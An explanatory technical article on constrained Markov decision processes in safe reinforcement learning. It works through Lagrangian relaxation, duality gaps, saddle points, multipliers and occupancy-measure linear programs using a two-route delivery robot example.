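# Lagrangian relaxation in constrained Markov decision processes and what the duality gap means for safe learning

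## The constrained decision problem and what its safety limit promises

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty, collects reward and must keep some cost within a budget. The cost may stand for energy, wear, risk or harm to people. CMDPs come from operations research and are now a standard model in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error under safety limits. A common way to solve a CMDP is Lagrangian relaxation, which drops the budget and instead penalizes the agent for cost. The best value of the relaxed problem can be higher than any policy can reach within the budget, and the difference is called the duality gap.

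### States, actions and policies

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent acts in a world that changes in steps. At each step, the world is in a state s, and the agent chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The world then moves to state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position and battery charge, and the transition probabilities would account for the chance that a wheel slips.

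A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and randomised if it may choose actions at random, such as going left with probability 0.7.

Since rewards arrive over many steps, the model needs a way to add them up. The usual one is to discount: a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of each further step, so that the value of a policy is

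V_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over everything random (the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own draws). A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. There is a second reading of the same formula that makes the numbers easier to interpret. Suppose that an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Step t then takes place with probability γᵗ, and V_r is simply the expected total reward of an episode. With γ = 0.9 an episode lasts ten steps on average.

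### Adding a budget

A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) to each step and a budget b. The expected discounted cost V_c(π) has the same form as V_r(π), with costs in place of rewards, and the problem is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint, and P* denotes the best reward that any feasible policy can reach. With several costs c₁, …, c_m, each cost has its own budget, and a feasible policy must respect all of them. Some works, such as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), instead require several kinds of reward to stay above a floor, which is equivalent to setting a budget on the negative of each reward.

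The definition doesn't guarantee that a feasible policy exists. If every available action costs at least 0.3 per step and γ = 0.9, V_c is at least 3 under every policy, so none can meet a budget of 2. When feasible policies do exist, a theorem cited in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) guarantees that some stationary policy is optimal, at least in the finite problems the paper considers. This can keep the search fairly simple, though the optimal policy may have to be randomised.

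The first tools for solving such problems came from linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. In 1960 d'Epenoux gave a linear program for discounted MDPs, and in the same year de Ghellinck and Manne each gave one for the average reward per step. The unknowns in the discounted program are the discounted time the agent spends on each action in each state, so a cost budget adds one more linear inequality. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covered the theory in detail for a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

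Reinforcement learning researchers took up the model slowly. Chow and colleagues wrote in 2018 that CMDPs had not been very popular in the field because the linear program needs known transition probabilities, and it was unclear how to extend it to an unknown model or to very large sets of states. The model has since become more popular. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven ways of writing a safety constraint and listed far more algorithms for the expected-cost budget than for any of the other six. They attributed its popularity to convenience, since cost has the same mathematical form as reward and methods that estimate and improve one can handle the other.

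### A robot with two routes

A minimal example has a single state. At every step, a robot carries a parcel by one of two routes and ends up back where it started. The fast route earns reward 1 but runs through a corridor where people walk, so each trip has cost 1. The slow route earns reward 0.4 and has cost 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost budget is 2.

Let x be the share of fast choices, with later steps discounted like everything else. If the robot tosses the same weighted coin before every trip, x is just the probability of "fast". Since the discount weights add up to 10,

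V_r = 10(0.4 + 0.6x) and V_c = 10x.

A robot that always takes the fast route has x = 1 and earns 10 at a cost of 10, five times the budget. A robot that never takes it earns 4 at no cost. Reward rises with x, so the best feasible policy uses the whole budget. Setting 10x = 2 gives x = 0.2 and P* = 10(0.4 + 0.12) = 5.2. Under the random-ending interpretation, the budget allows an average of two trips through the busy corridor per episode, out of an average of ten.

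A second constraint can change which budget limits the reward. Suppose a fast trip also uses 0.5 units of energy, a slow one uses 0.2, and the energy budget is 2.3. Expected energy use is 2 + 3x, so x can be at most 0.1. The best reward falls to 4.6, and half of the corridor budget goes unused.

### A budget or a hand-picked penalty

The designer could avoid constraints by subtracting a penalty w from the reward for each unit of cost and training the robot with ordinary reinforcement learning, but w is hard to choose. At w = 0.5, a fast trip is worth 0.5 after the penalty, which is more than 0.4, so the best policy always takes the fast route and V_c is 10. At w = 0.7, a fast trip is worth only 0.3, so the robot never takes one.

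If new flooring speeds up the slow route and raises its reward from 0.4 to 0.6, the penalty of 0.5 goes from preventing no fast trips to preventing all of them. The budget doesn't need to change, because it still allows one fast trip in five, and the best feasible reward becomes 6.8. Someone who knows the building but nothing about reinforcement learning can also judge whether two passages per episode are too many.

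In this example a designer can calculate the effect of a penalty by hand, but in a real problem the effect depends on transition probabilities that nobody knows before training. Paternain and colleagues say that, for CMDPs in general, there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the value that the final policy attains on the corresponding requirement, so tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, even for an expert.

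Experiments outside reinforcement learning suggest how much work it takes to tune a penalty coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that gives 70%. In another example, they needed seven full training runs to find a workable coefficient for removing half of a neural network's parameters.

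A penalty coefficient that works in one setting may also fail in another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, controlled heating and cooling in simulated buildings and compared a penalty on uncomfortable temperatures with a hard limit on them. Their best coefficient did 0.2% better than the hard limit in the 30 scenarios used for tuning but 3.9% worse on 48 unseen buildings. It did 11.6% worse in Phoenix but no worse in Atlanta or Singapore. A smaller coefficient, which had been 7.5% worse than the hard limit during tuning, was 379% worse on the new buildings. The results differ because a penalty works only if it exceeds the marginal cost of keeping people comfortable (the multiplier in Lagrangian methods), and this cost varies with building and climate. The hard limit applied to the predicted temperature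 at every step, not to an expected total, so the result is stronger evidence against reusing a penalty across buildings than in favor of average budgets.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated level improves accountability. A model either meets the level or fails to, and anyone who relaxes it has visibly changed the problem. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

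A penalty is the right formulation when the designer has an exchange rate and no threshold, for instance when a building owner knows what an hour of discomfort is worth in money. When Chen and colleagues rescored their runs with the weight on comfort cut to a hundredth of its original value, the best penalty beat the hard limit by 28%, because full comfort was no longer worth its cost. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. A safety limit is usually such a requirement, though someone still has to choose its value.

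### What V_c ≤ b guarantees

The constraint V_c ≤ b is a statement about an average over episodes. It places no limit on any single episode.

The robot example shows how differently a robot can behave while meeting the same limit on expected cost. One optimal policy chooses at random before each trip, going fast with probability 0.2. Another approach, called a mixture of policies, makes one random choice at the start of the episode. With probability 0.2 the robot goes fast on every trip, and otherwise it never does. The expected cost is 10 in one episode out of five and zero in the other four, so the average is 2 and the constraint holds. The expected reward is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, the same as before. If episodes end after each step with probability 0.1, the two approaches compare as follows.

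| | Coin toss before every trip | One draw per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward V_r | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Expected cost V_c | 2 | 2 |
| Episodes with no fast trip | 29% | 80% |
| Episodes with 10 or more fast trips | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Episodes with 20 or more fast trips | 0.02% | 2.7% |

The CMDP ranks these robots equally, since both are feasible and optimal. Whether the difference between them matters depends on what the cost represents. If it is floor wear, probably only the total matters. But if twenty passages in one episode mean someone almost certainly gets hurt, the second robot is much worse.

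If costs are never negative, a limit on the average cost also limits how often episodes can have a high cost. With V_c ≤ 2, at most one episode in five can cost 10 or more, and at most one in a hundred can cost 200 or more. The constraint alone gives no stronger guarantee for single episodes, since it would still be satisfied if one episode in a hundred cost 200 and the rest cost nothing.

V_c also averages over starting states. Suppose one episode in ten begins in a hospital ward and the rest in a warehouse. A robot that always goes fast in the ward and never in the warehouse has V_c = 0.1 × 10 = 1, well within the budget, although all of the cost falls on the patients. To prevent this, a designer can give the ward its own cost function and budget.

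The constraint also does not cover the training period. It applies to the policy being evaluated, so a learning algorithm may try many infeasible policies before it finds a feasible one. Chow and colleagues want safety during training as well, because an exploratory action can permanently damage a robot's hardware.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) criticizes all CMDP methods for satisfying safety limits only on average, and proposes an alternative that aims at safety at all times. The criticism describes the constraint accurately. It is a serious objection where a single violation is unacceptable, but a much weaker one where the limit is on wear or energy use.

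### Limits on steps, episodes, peaks and failures

A designer who wants more than an average has several other constraints to choose from, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

*Every step.* The strictest version requires c(s, a) to stay below a threshold at each step with certainty. This is too blunt to be useful for the robot, because a threshold below 1 forbids the fast route altogether and leaves a reward of 4, while a threshold of 1 or more permits it on every trip. Wachi and colleagues also list a milder version, in which only the expected cost of each step must stay below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, this version allows some fast trips, but it does not rule out the robot that draws once per episode, because that robot still has a 0.2 chance of going fast at any given step.

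Often the natural requirement is that the total cost of each episode stay within the budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Limiting the expected cost does not guarantee this. If the battery holds 60 kilowatt-hours, and nine trips in ten need 50 while the tenth needs 80, the average is 53 and the expected-cost constraint holds, but the car runs out of energy on one trip in ten.

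Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a limit on the total cost that must hold with certainty into a limit on each step, by keeping track of the remaining budget. After each step the agent subtracts that step's cost and divides the remainder by γ, because later costs count for less. The robot starts with 2. A fast trip leaves 1.11 and a second one leaves 0.12, after which it has to make twenty slow trips before the remainder is at least 1 again. If it goes fast whenever the remainder is at least 1, its discounted cost over an endless episode is exactly 2 and its reward is 5.2, the same as P*. The stricter limit doesn't lower the reward here, because nothing in the robot's world is random and the policy may depend on past costs. Where costs are partly random, the agent has to hold some budget in reserve, and Wachi and colleagues note that such strict formulations usually lower the reward.

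A constraint can instead limit the peak cost, which is the highest cost at any step of an episode, or the expected value of that peak. This reverses the ranking of the two robots. The robot that tosses a coin before every trip makes at least one fast trip in 71% of its episodes, so its expected peak cost is 0.71, compared with 0.2 for the robot that draws once per episode. Peak cost also creates separate mathematical difficulties because it is not a sum over steps.

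For collisions, the obvious requirement is that the probability of any collision during an episode stay below, say, 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026), which trains a small drone to fly between waypoints without hitting obstacles, points out that this requirement is not equivalent to an expected-cost budget, although a budget with a suitable cost can guarantee it. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 keeps the probability of failure at or below 5%.

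The inequality can be very loose. If a robot gets stuck against a wall for twenty steps in one episode out of 200, its probability of failure is 0.5%, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.1, twice the budget. The designer would reject this policy even though its probability of failure is a tenth of the allowed limit.

The inequality also needs an undiscounted count, as Wachi and colleagues specify, because discounting understates the risk of later collisions. With γ = 0.9, a collision at step 50 has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A policy that collides at step 50 of every episode would therefore use only about a tenth of a discounted budget of 0.05. The discounted figure is an accurate measure of risk only if episodes tend to end long before step 50.

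## How Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit with a price

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP by replacing one search over all policies with a small search over actions in each state. It rests on Bellman's equation,

V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] },

where V*(s) is the best value the agent can obtain from state s onwards and s′ is the next state. The equation works because the best plan from s′ onwards is the same however the agent reached s′. A budget on total expected cost removes this independence. Whether the robot can afford a fast trip now depends on how many it will make later. If chance plays a part, it even depends on what the robot would have done had events gone differently.

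### Why a budget breaks step-by-step planning

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives a small example of the difficulty, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through it in detail. A system starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent chooses action a or b. Action a earns $10 per step and leads to bad states at most 5% of the time, while action b earns $20 per step and leads to them 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

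An agent that started in y would take b, which is well within the limit. For an agent that starts in x, b is infeasible, because the average over the two branches would be 15%. The best policy from x therefore takes an action in y that is not the best one for a problem starting in y. (The example uses long-run averages instead of discounted sums, but discounted budgets cause the same trouble.)

Chong and colleagues explain that the unlucky branch has already used up part of the allowance. Since 20% and 5% average to 12.5%, the limit in y is 5%, which makes a the right choice. They admit that this may not satisfy Haviv. An agent in y knows it can no longer reach the other region, yet the time it would have spent there still rules out b. They conclude that a constraint should cover only what the agent can control, and it could not control the 20%. Haviv notes that limits on each individual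 run avoid this drawback.

One way to restore step-by-step planning is to make the remaining budget part of the state, as Wachi and colleagues do for limits that must hold with certainty. *Dynamic Programming and Lagrange Multipliers* (Bellman, 1956) starts with the same method for allocation problems without randomness. Each budget adds a variable to the value function, so tracking three budgets at 100 levels each multiplies the number of table entries by a million. To avoid this growth, Bellman proposed charging a price for some of the resources and tracking only the others exactly. In one control problem, a single price reduced the value function from three variables to two.

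### An ordinary MDP at a fixed price

Lagrangian relaxation of a CMDP puts a price on every budgeted cost. With one budget, let λ ≥ 0 be the price per unit of cost, called the multiplier. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b).

A policy pays λ for each unit of expected cost above b and receives λ for each unit below it. Writing out both values and grouping the terms by step gives

L(π, λ) = E[(r₀ − λc₀) + γ(r₁ − λc₁) + γ²(r₂ − λc₂) + …] + λb.

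The term λb is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. The rest of the Lagrangian is the value of an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transitions, but with reward r − λc. Bellman's equation applies again, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any existing method for unconstrained policy optimisation can maximise this value.

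In Haviv's example, suppose each bad step costs $250. Action b is then worth 20 − 25 = −5 dollars per step and action a is worth at least 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so an agent in y prefers a. The agent can choose without considering the other branch because the price is all it needs to know about the rest of the problem.

Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, give a larger example of such a decision. In each time slot, a central scheduler chooses which sensor, if any, should transmit a reading, subject to limits on how often each sensor may transmit and how often all of them together may. At fixed prices, the scheduler compares the price of using a sensor with how much a transmission would reduce the error cost, now and in later slots. If no transmission is worth its price, the scheduler stays idle. They also prove that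 at any fixed prices some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, even though the original problem with its limits may need a randomised one.

The price is the same at every step because all steps share one budget. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, instead limited the expected cost of each step separately. Each step then needs its own multiplier, so the reward function r − λc changes over time. Algorithms for infinite-horizon problems usually assume that it is fixed. To keep a constant multiplier, they assumed that any policy within the cumulative limit also stays within the limit at every step.

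The Lagrangian gives a policy credit for staying below the safety limit because it is linear in cost. This linearity also makes it easy to maximise, since the penalty splits into a separate penalty for each step and Bellman's equation applies. A designer could instead penalise only the excess, λ·max(0, V_c(π) − b). This would work very well for the robot, since the best share of fast trips would be exactly 0.2 at any price above 0.6. But whether a policy was penalised would then depend on its total expected cost, so the penalty would not split by step, and Bellman's equation would fail as before.

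### The original problem as a max-min

At a fixed price, nothing forces the policy to respect the budget. To recover the original problem, let an adversary choose the price after seeing the policy:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

If π is feasible, V_c(π) − b is zero or negative, so a positive multiplier λ either leaves the Lagrangian unchanged or increases it. The inner minimum is therefore V_r(π), reached at λ = 0. If π is infeasible, V_c(π) − b is positive, so the Lagrangian decreases without limit as λ grows, and the inner minimum is minus infinity.

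For the robot that always takes the fast route, L = 10 − 8λ, which decreases without bound as λ grows. For the robot that never takes it, L = 4 + 2λ, which is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals 4. Maximizing over policies then rules out every policy whose minimum over λ is minus infinity and leaves the feasible policy with the highest reward, so the max-min value is P*.

This form is exact but no easier to solve than the original. The adversary's reply depends on the policy's total cost, so the agent still cannot plan one step at a time.

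### The dual problem and weak duality

The dual problem reverses the order. The adversary has to announce a price first, and the agent then chooses its best policy at that price. The agent's best result is the dual function,

d(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ),

and the adversary picks the price that makes it smallest:

D* = min over λ ≥ 0 of d(λ).

Every evaluation of d(λ) is now an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent is also better off, or at least no worse off, because it can adapt its policy to a price that no longer moves. The proof takes one line. For any feasible policy π and any λ ≥ 0,

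V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b) = L(π, λ) ≤ d(λ).

The first inequality holds because the charge on a feasible policy is never positive, and the second because d(λ) is the maximum over all policies. Both hold for the best feasible policy and the price λ that minimises d(λ), so P* ≤ D*. This result is called weak duality, and it means that the duality gap D* − P* is never negative. When the objective is a cost to be minimised, as in the work of Sun and Pappas, the inequality is reversed and the dual value is a lower bound.

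The proof does not use the Markov property, randomisation or any assumption about the shape of the policy set. It applies to both lookup tables and neural networks, as long as P* and d(λ) refer to the same set of policies. It also makes d(λ) useful at prices far from the best one. Suppose a designer has a feasible robot that earns 5.0 and has computed d(0.7) = 5.4. No feasible robot can earn more than 5.4, so the designer's robot earns at most 0.4 less than the best feasible one.

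This check requires the true maximum of the Lagrangian. Suppose training at λ = 0.5 gets stuck on the policy that never goes fast. The Lagrangian of that policy is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, while the true d(0.5) is 6. Someone who mistook 5 for the dual value would conclude that no feasible robot can earn more than 5, although 5.2 is possible. Reinforcement learning with neural networks rarely comes with proof that it has found the maximum, so a dual value from such training is an estimate and may lie below P*.

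### Why the dual function is convex

For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with intercept V_r(π) and slope b − V_c(π). The line falls if the policy is infeasible and rises if it has budget to spare. The dual function equals the highest of these lines at each λ. The maximum of any collection of straight lines is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or stays straight, so every local minimum of the dual function is also a global one. This holds even if a search over the set of policies can easily get stuck.

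The dual problem also has only one unknown per constraint. A stationary policy for a robot with 10,000 possible positions and five moves takes 50,000 probabilities to describe, but with a single constraint the dual has one unknown. Sometimes the number can be reduced further. Sun and Pappas's scheduling problem limits each sensor's transmissions as well as the total, so K sensors give K + 1 constraints. Because the total is the sum of the sensors' transmissions, the prices affect the schedule only through K sums, each adding the overall price to one sensor's own price.

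Paternain and colleagues stress that the search over policies is non-convex and has infinitely many dimensions when states and actions are continuous, while the dual problem is convex and has only as many dimensions as there are constraints. They also point out that computing d(λ) for even one value of λ requires solving an unconstrained reinforcement learning problem, which is still non-convex.

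Once the agent has the best policy at a given price, the slope of the dual function is the budget minus that policy's cost. If the cost V_c is 10 and the budget is 2, the slope is −8 and the price should rise. Sun and Pappas observe that solving Bellman's equation once therefore gives both the dual value and a direction in which to move the price. Learning algorithms use the same fact when they adjust the price λ during training.

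### The robot's dual function

At price λ, a fast trip is worth 1 − λ to the robot and a slow one 0.4. It repeats the better one at every step, and the discount weights add up to 10, so

d(λ) = 10·max(1 − λ, 0.4) + 2λ.

When λ is below 0.6, the formula reduces to 10 − 8λ, which is the line for the robot that always goes fast. When λ is above 0.6, it reduces to 4 + 2λ, the line for the robot that never goes fast.

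| Price λ | Best policy at that price | Its reward V_r | Its cost V_c | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | always fast | 10 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | always fast | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.6 | every policy ties | 4 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 1 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The smallest value is 5.2, at λ* = 0.6. The best feasible reward P* is also 5.2, so the duality gap is zero.

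The dual finds the right value but does not identify the right policy. At a price of 0.6, the two routes are equally good once the price is deducted, so going fast one time in five scores the same as always going fast, which uses five times the budget. At any other price, the optimal policy is either always to go fast or never to do so.

Setting the price λ too high can lose reward. Raising λ from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the robot's policy safe but lowers its reward to 4, which is 1.2 below the constrained solution, and raising λ further does not recover the difference. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which applies the relaxation to deep reinforcement learning, states that the relaxed solution converges to the constrained one as λ increases, and suggests raising λ until the constraint holds. The robot is a counterexample to the convergence claim, which would be correct if the penalty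 applied only to the excess over the limit.

The policies found at the wrong prices are still optimal, but for different budgets. Suppose π maximises the Lagrangian at some price λ and has cost C. Any other policy that costs no more than C must also earn no more, since otherwise it would have a higher Lagrangian. So π is optimal for a budget of C. In the table, "always fast" is the solution for a budget of 10 and "never fast" for a budget of 0. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called multipliers "fail-safe" because any solution they lead to is a true one, although they may not lead to one. The method applies to any real-valued objective on any set.

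*Letters to the Editor* (1965), a reply in the journal *Operations Research*, disputed the term. It argued that in simple non-convex cases, each priced problem is easy to solve, but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation for the budget of interest. Everett's guarantee still holds, but it is little help to a designer with a budget of 2 when the prices produce only 0 or 10. The robot avoids this problem because it can randomise between its two routes.

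### Saddle points and complementary slackness

To identify the right policy among those that tie, it helps to look at both players at once. A saddle point is a pair (π*, λ*) such that

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ) for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0.

The left inequality means that the agent cannot do better at the current price, and the right one means that the adversary cannot lower the Lagrangian by changing the price. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) sets the same two conditions as the goal of its algorithm, with the signs reversed because it minimises cost.

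The right inequality has two consequences. First, π* must be feasible, since otherwise the adversary could raise the price and lower the Lagrangian. Second, if π* leaves some of the budget unused, λ* must be zero, because the adversary would remove any positive price to stop paying the credit. Together they give

λ*(V_c(π*) − b) = 0,

a condition called complementary slackness. Either the price is zero or the policy uses the budget exactly.

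At a saddle point the penalty term is therefore zero, so L(π*, λ*) equals V_r(π*). It also equals d(λ*), by the left inequality. Since π* is feasible and d(λ*) is an upper bound on the value of every feasible policy, π* is optimal, λ* solves the dual and the gap is zero. Conversely, if the gap is zero, any optimal policy and any λ that solves the dual form a saddle point. Whether a CMDP has a saddle point depends on the set of policies allowed, and the next section proves that allowing randomised policies is enough under mild conditions.

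For the robot, the policy that goes fast with probability 0.2 and the price 0.6 form a saddle point. The policy's cost equals the limit of 2, so its Lagrangian is 5.2 at every price, and the adversary cannot lower it by changing the price. At price 0.6, every policy has a Lagrangian of 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, so the robot cannot raise it by changing its policy. "Always fast" at 0.6 also has a Lagrangian of 5.2, but the adversary can lower it by raising the price, so that pair is not a saddle point.

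Chong and colleagues turn these conditions into a test for optimality. A policy is optimal if it is feasible, the price is non-negative, complementary slackness holds, and the policy solves Bellman's equation for the priced reward along every path it can follow. A designer can use this test to check a proposed policy and price without knowing how anyone found them.

### What the multiplier measures

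Bellman noted in 1956 that multipliers are closely connected with "marginal returns" or "prices". In the robot example, with a budget b between 0 and 10, the best share of fast trips is b/10 and the best reward is 4 + 0.6b. One more unit of budget allows one more fast trip, which yields 0.6 more reward than the slow trip it replaces. The multiplier λ* = 0.6 is the reward gained per extra unit of budget, or lost per unit taken away.

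For larger changes, weak duality implies that the optimal price λ* for the old budget still gives an upper bound on the best reward under the new one. So if the duality gap is zero, increasing the budget by Δ raises the best reward by at most λ*Δ. Raising the robot's budget from 2 to 3 gains the full 0.6. Raising it from 2 to 20 gains only 4.8, far less than the bound of 10.8, because the robot already goes fast on every trip at a budget of 10 and more budget adds no reward. With a budget of 12, λ* is zero, as complementary slackness requires.

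At a budget of exactly 10, every multiplier from 0 to 0.6 solves the dual, because adding a unit of budget doesn't increase the reward, while removing one reduces it by 0.6. An algorithm may report any value in this range, so a designer should be careful about reading a multiplier as an exact exchange rate between budget and reward.

With several budgets, the multipliers show which ones limit the reward. In the earlier variant with a corridor budget of 2 and an energy budget of 2.3, a fast trip uses 0.3 more energy than a slow one and earns 0.6 more reward. The energy multiplier that makes the two routes equally good is therefore 0.6/0.3 = 2. The corridor multiplier is zero because the robot uses only half of that budget. A designer could therefore get more reward from a bigger battery, but not from a looser corridor limit.

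### What the relaxation allows

"Relaxation" means that the agent may now do things that the original problem forbids. *Lagrange dual problem*, a Virginia Tech course page that draws on Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, gives the example of a firm that has to stay within its resource limits. The firm is then allowed to exceed those limits for a fixed price per unit and to sell any unused allowance at the same price. It could still make its old choices and sell whatever it had left over, so its best profit cannot be lower than before.

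The robot can now exceed its budget if it accepts a penalty. At λ = 0.5 it makes all ten trips through the corridor, and a penalty of 4 for the eight trips over budget leaves it with 6, which is more than any feasible policy earns. The penalty exists only in the calculation and does not protect the people in the corridor. The 6 is an upper bound on what a robot could earn within the budget, and it would be a mistake to report it as the performance of a safe robot.

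λ* depends on how much reward the agent gives up to meet the limit, so it doesn't measure harm. It changes whenever the safe alternative gets better or worse. The faster flooring from the earlier example lowers λ* from 0.6 to 0.4, although a fast trip is just as dangerous as before.

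## Why the duality gap is zero when policies may randomise

In the two-route example, the dual value D* and the best feasible reward P* are both 5.2. Under mild conditions, D* and P* are equal in every standard CMDP whose policies may randomise. This is surprising because the usual guarantee of a zero gap covers problems that maximise a concave function over a convex set, and a CMDP generally has neither a concave objective nor a convex feasible set.

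A robot with two decisions shows why not. It starts in a hall, where it enters a hospital ward with probability p and otherwise stops for good. In the ward it delivers a parcel with probability q, which earns 10 and disturbs a patient at a cost of 1, and then it stops. Delivery comes one step after the start, so with γ = 0.9,

V_r = 9pq and V_c = 0.9pq.

A robot that always enters and always delivers earns 9, and one that never does either earns 0. Halfway between them, at p = q = 0.5, the reward is only 2.25, well below the average of 4.5, so V_r is not concave. The feasible set isn't convex either. Suppose the budget is 0.2. A robot that always enters but never delivers has zero cost, and so does one that never enters but would always deliver if it did. The policy halfway between these two has a cost of 0.225, which exceeds the budget. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence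 and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, identify the same two obstacles for CMDPs in general.

### Occupancy measures

The curvature disappears if the unknown is the time a policy spends on each action instead of the probability of choosing it. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where Pr is the probability under π. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. In the two-route example, the share x of fast trips was already an occupancy measure.

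Reward and cost are both linear in ρ:

V_r(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and V_c(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a),

with sums over all states and actions. Not every list of shares is possible, since a robot can't spend time in a ward without first going there. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, the shares must satisfy a flow equation for every state:

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

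The left side is the time spent in s. The right side covers the two ways of getting there, starting in s or arriving from another state-action pair.

The converse also holds: any non-negative ρ that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To find the policy, divide the time spent on each action by the total time spent in the state:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a ρ(s, a).

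If ρ assigns no time to a state, π can choose any action there. To see that π has occupancy measure ρ, note that once π is fixed, the flow equations become a linear system for the total time in each state, which has exactly one solution because γ < 1. Both ρ and the occupancy measure of π solve this system, so they are equal.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses this argument to show that stationary policies are sufficient. Even if a policy depends on the full history or on a single random draw at the start, its occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations. Some stationary policy therefore has the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward and cost.

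The ward example shows how this differs from averaging the action probabilities. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether the robot always enters and delivers or does neither. It enters the ward in half of all episodes, and once there it always delivers. The formula gives p = 0.5 and q = 1, which earns 4.5, the average of 9 and 0. Averaging the action probabilities gives p = q = 0.5, which earns less because it includes what the idle robot would have done in a ward it never enters.

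### The CMDP as a linear program

With ρ as the unknown, the CMDP becomes a linear program:

maximise (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b, the flow equation for every state, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The program for the two-route robot has two unknowns, ρ(fast) and ρ(slow), which must add up to 1 by the flow equation. It maximises 10ρ(fast) + 4ρ(slow) subject to 10ρ(fast) ≤ 2, and its solution is ρ(fast) = 0.2.

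Linear programs are relatively easy to solve, but reinforcement learning researchers rarely solve this one directly, because the flow equations contain the unknown transition probabilities. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) describes algorithms that first estimate these probabilities from data and then solve the program, which works when the tables are small. Ding and colleagues prefer to search over policies directly, because a neural network can represent a policy for a very large set of states, and simulated runs are enough to estimate how to improve it.

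The program also assumes that reward and cost share a discount factor, since ρ depends on γ. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Feinberg showing that when each constraint has its own discount factor, even checking whether a feasible policy exists can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

The linear program also shows that some optimal policy randomises in at most m states, where m is the number of budgets. A linear program like this one always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. At a corner, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that the unknowns be non-negative. With |S| states and m budgets, at most |S| + m entries of ρ are non-zero. If the policy visits every state, each state uses at least one of these entries, which leaves at most m for additional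 actions. For example, a robot with 10,000 positions and one budget needs to randomise in at most one position.

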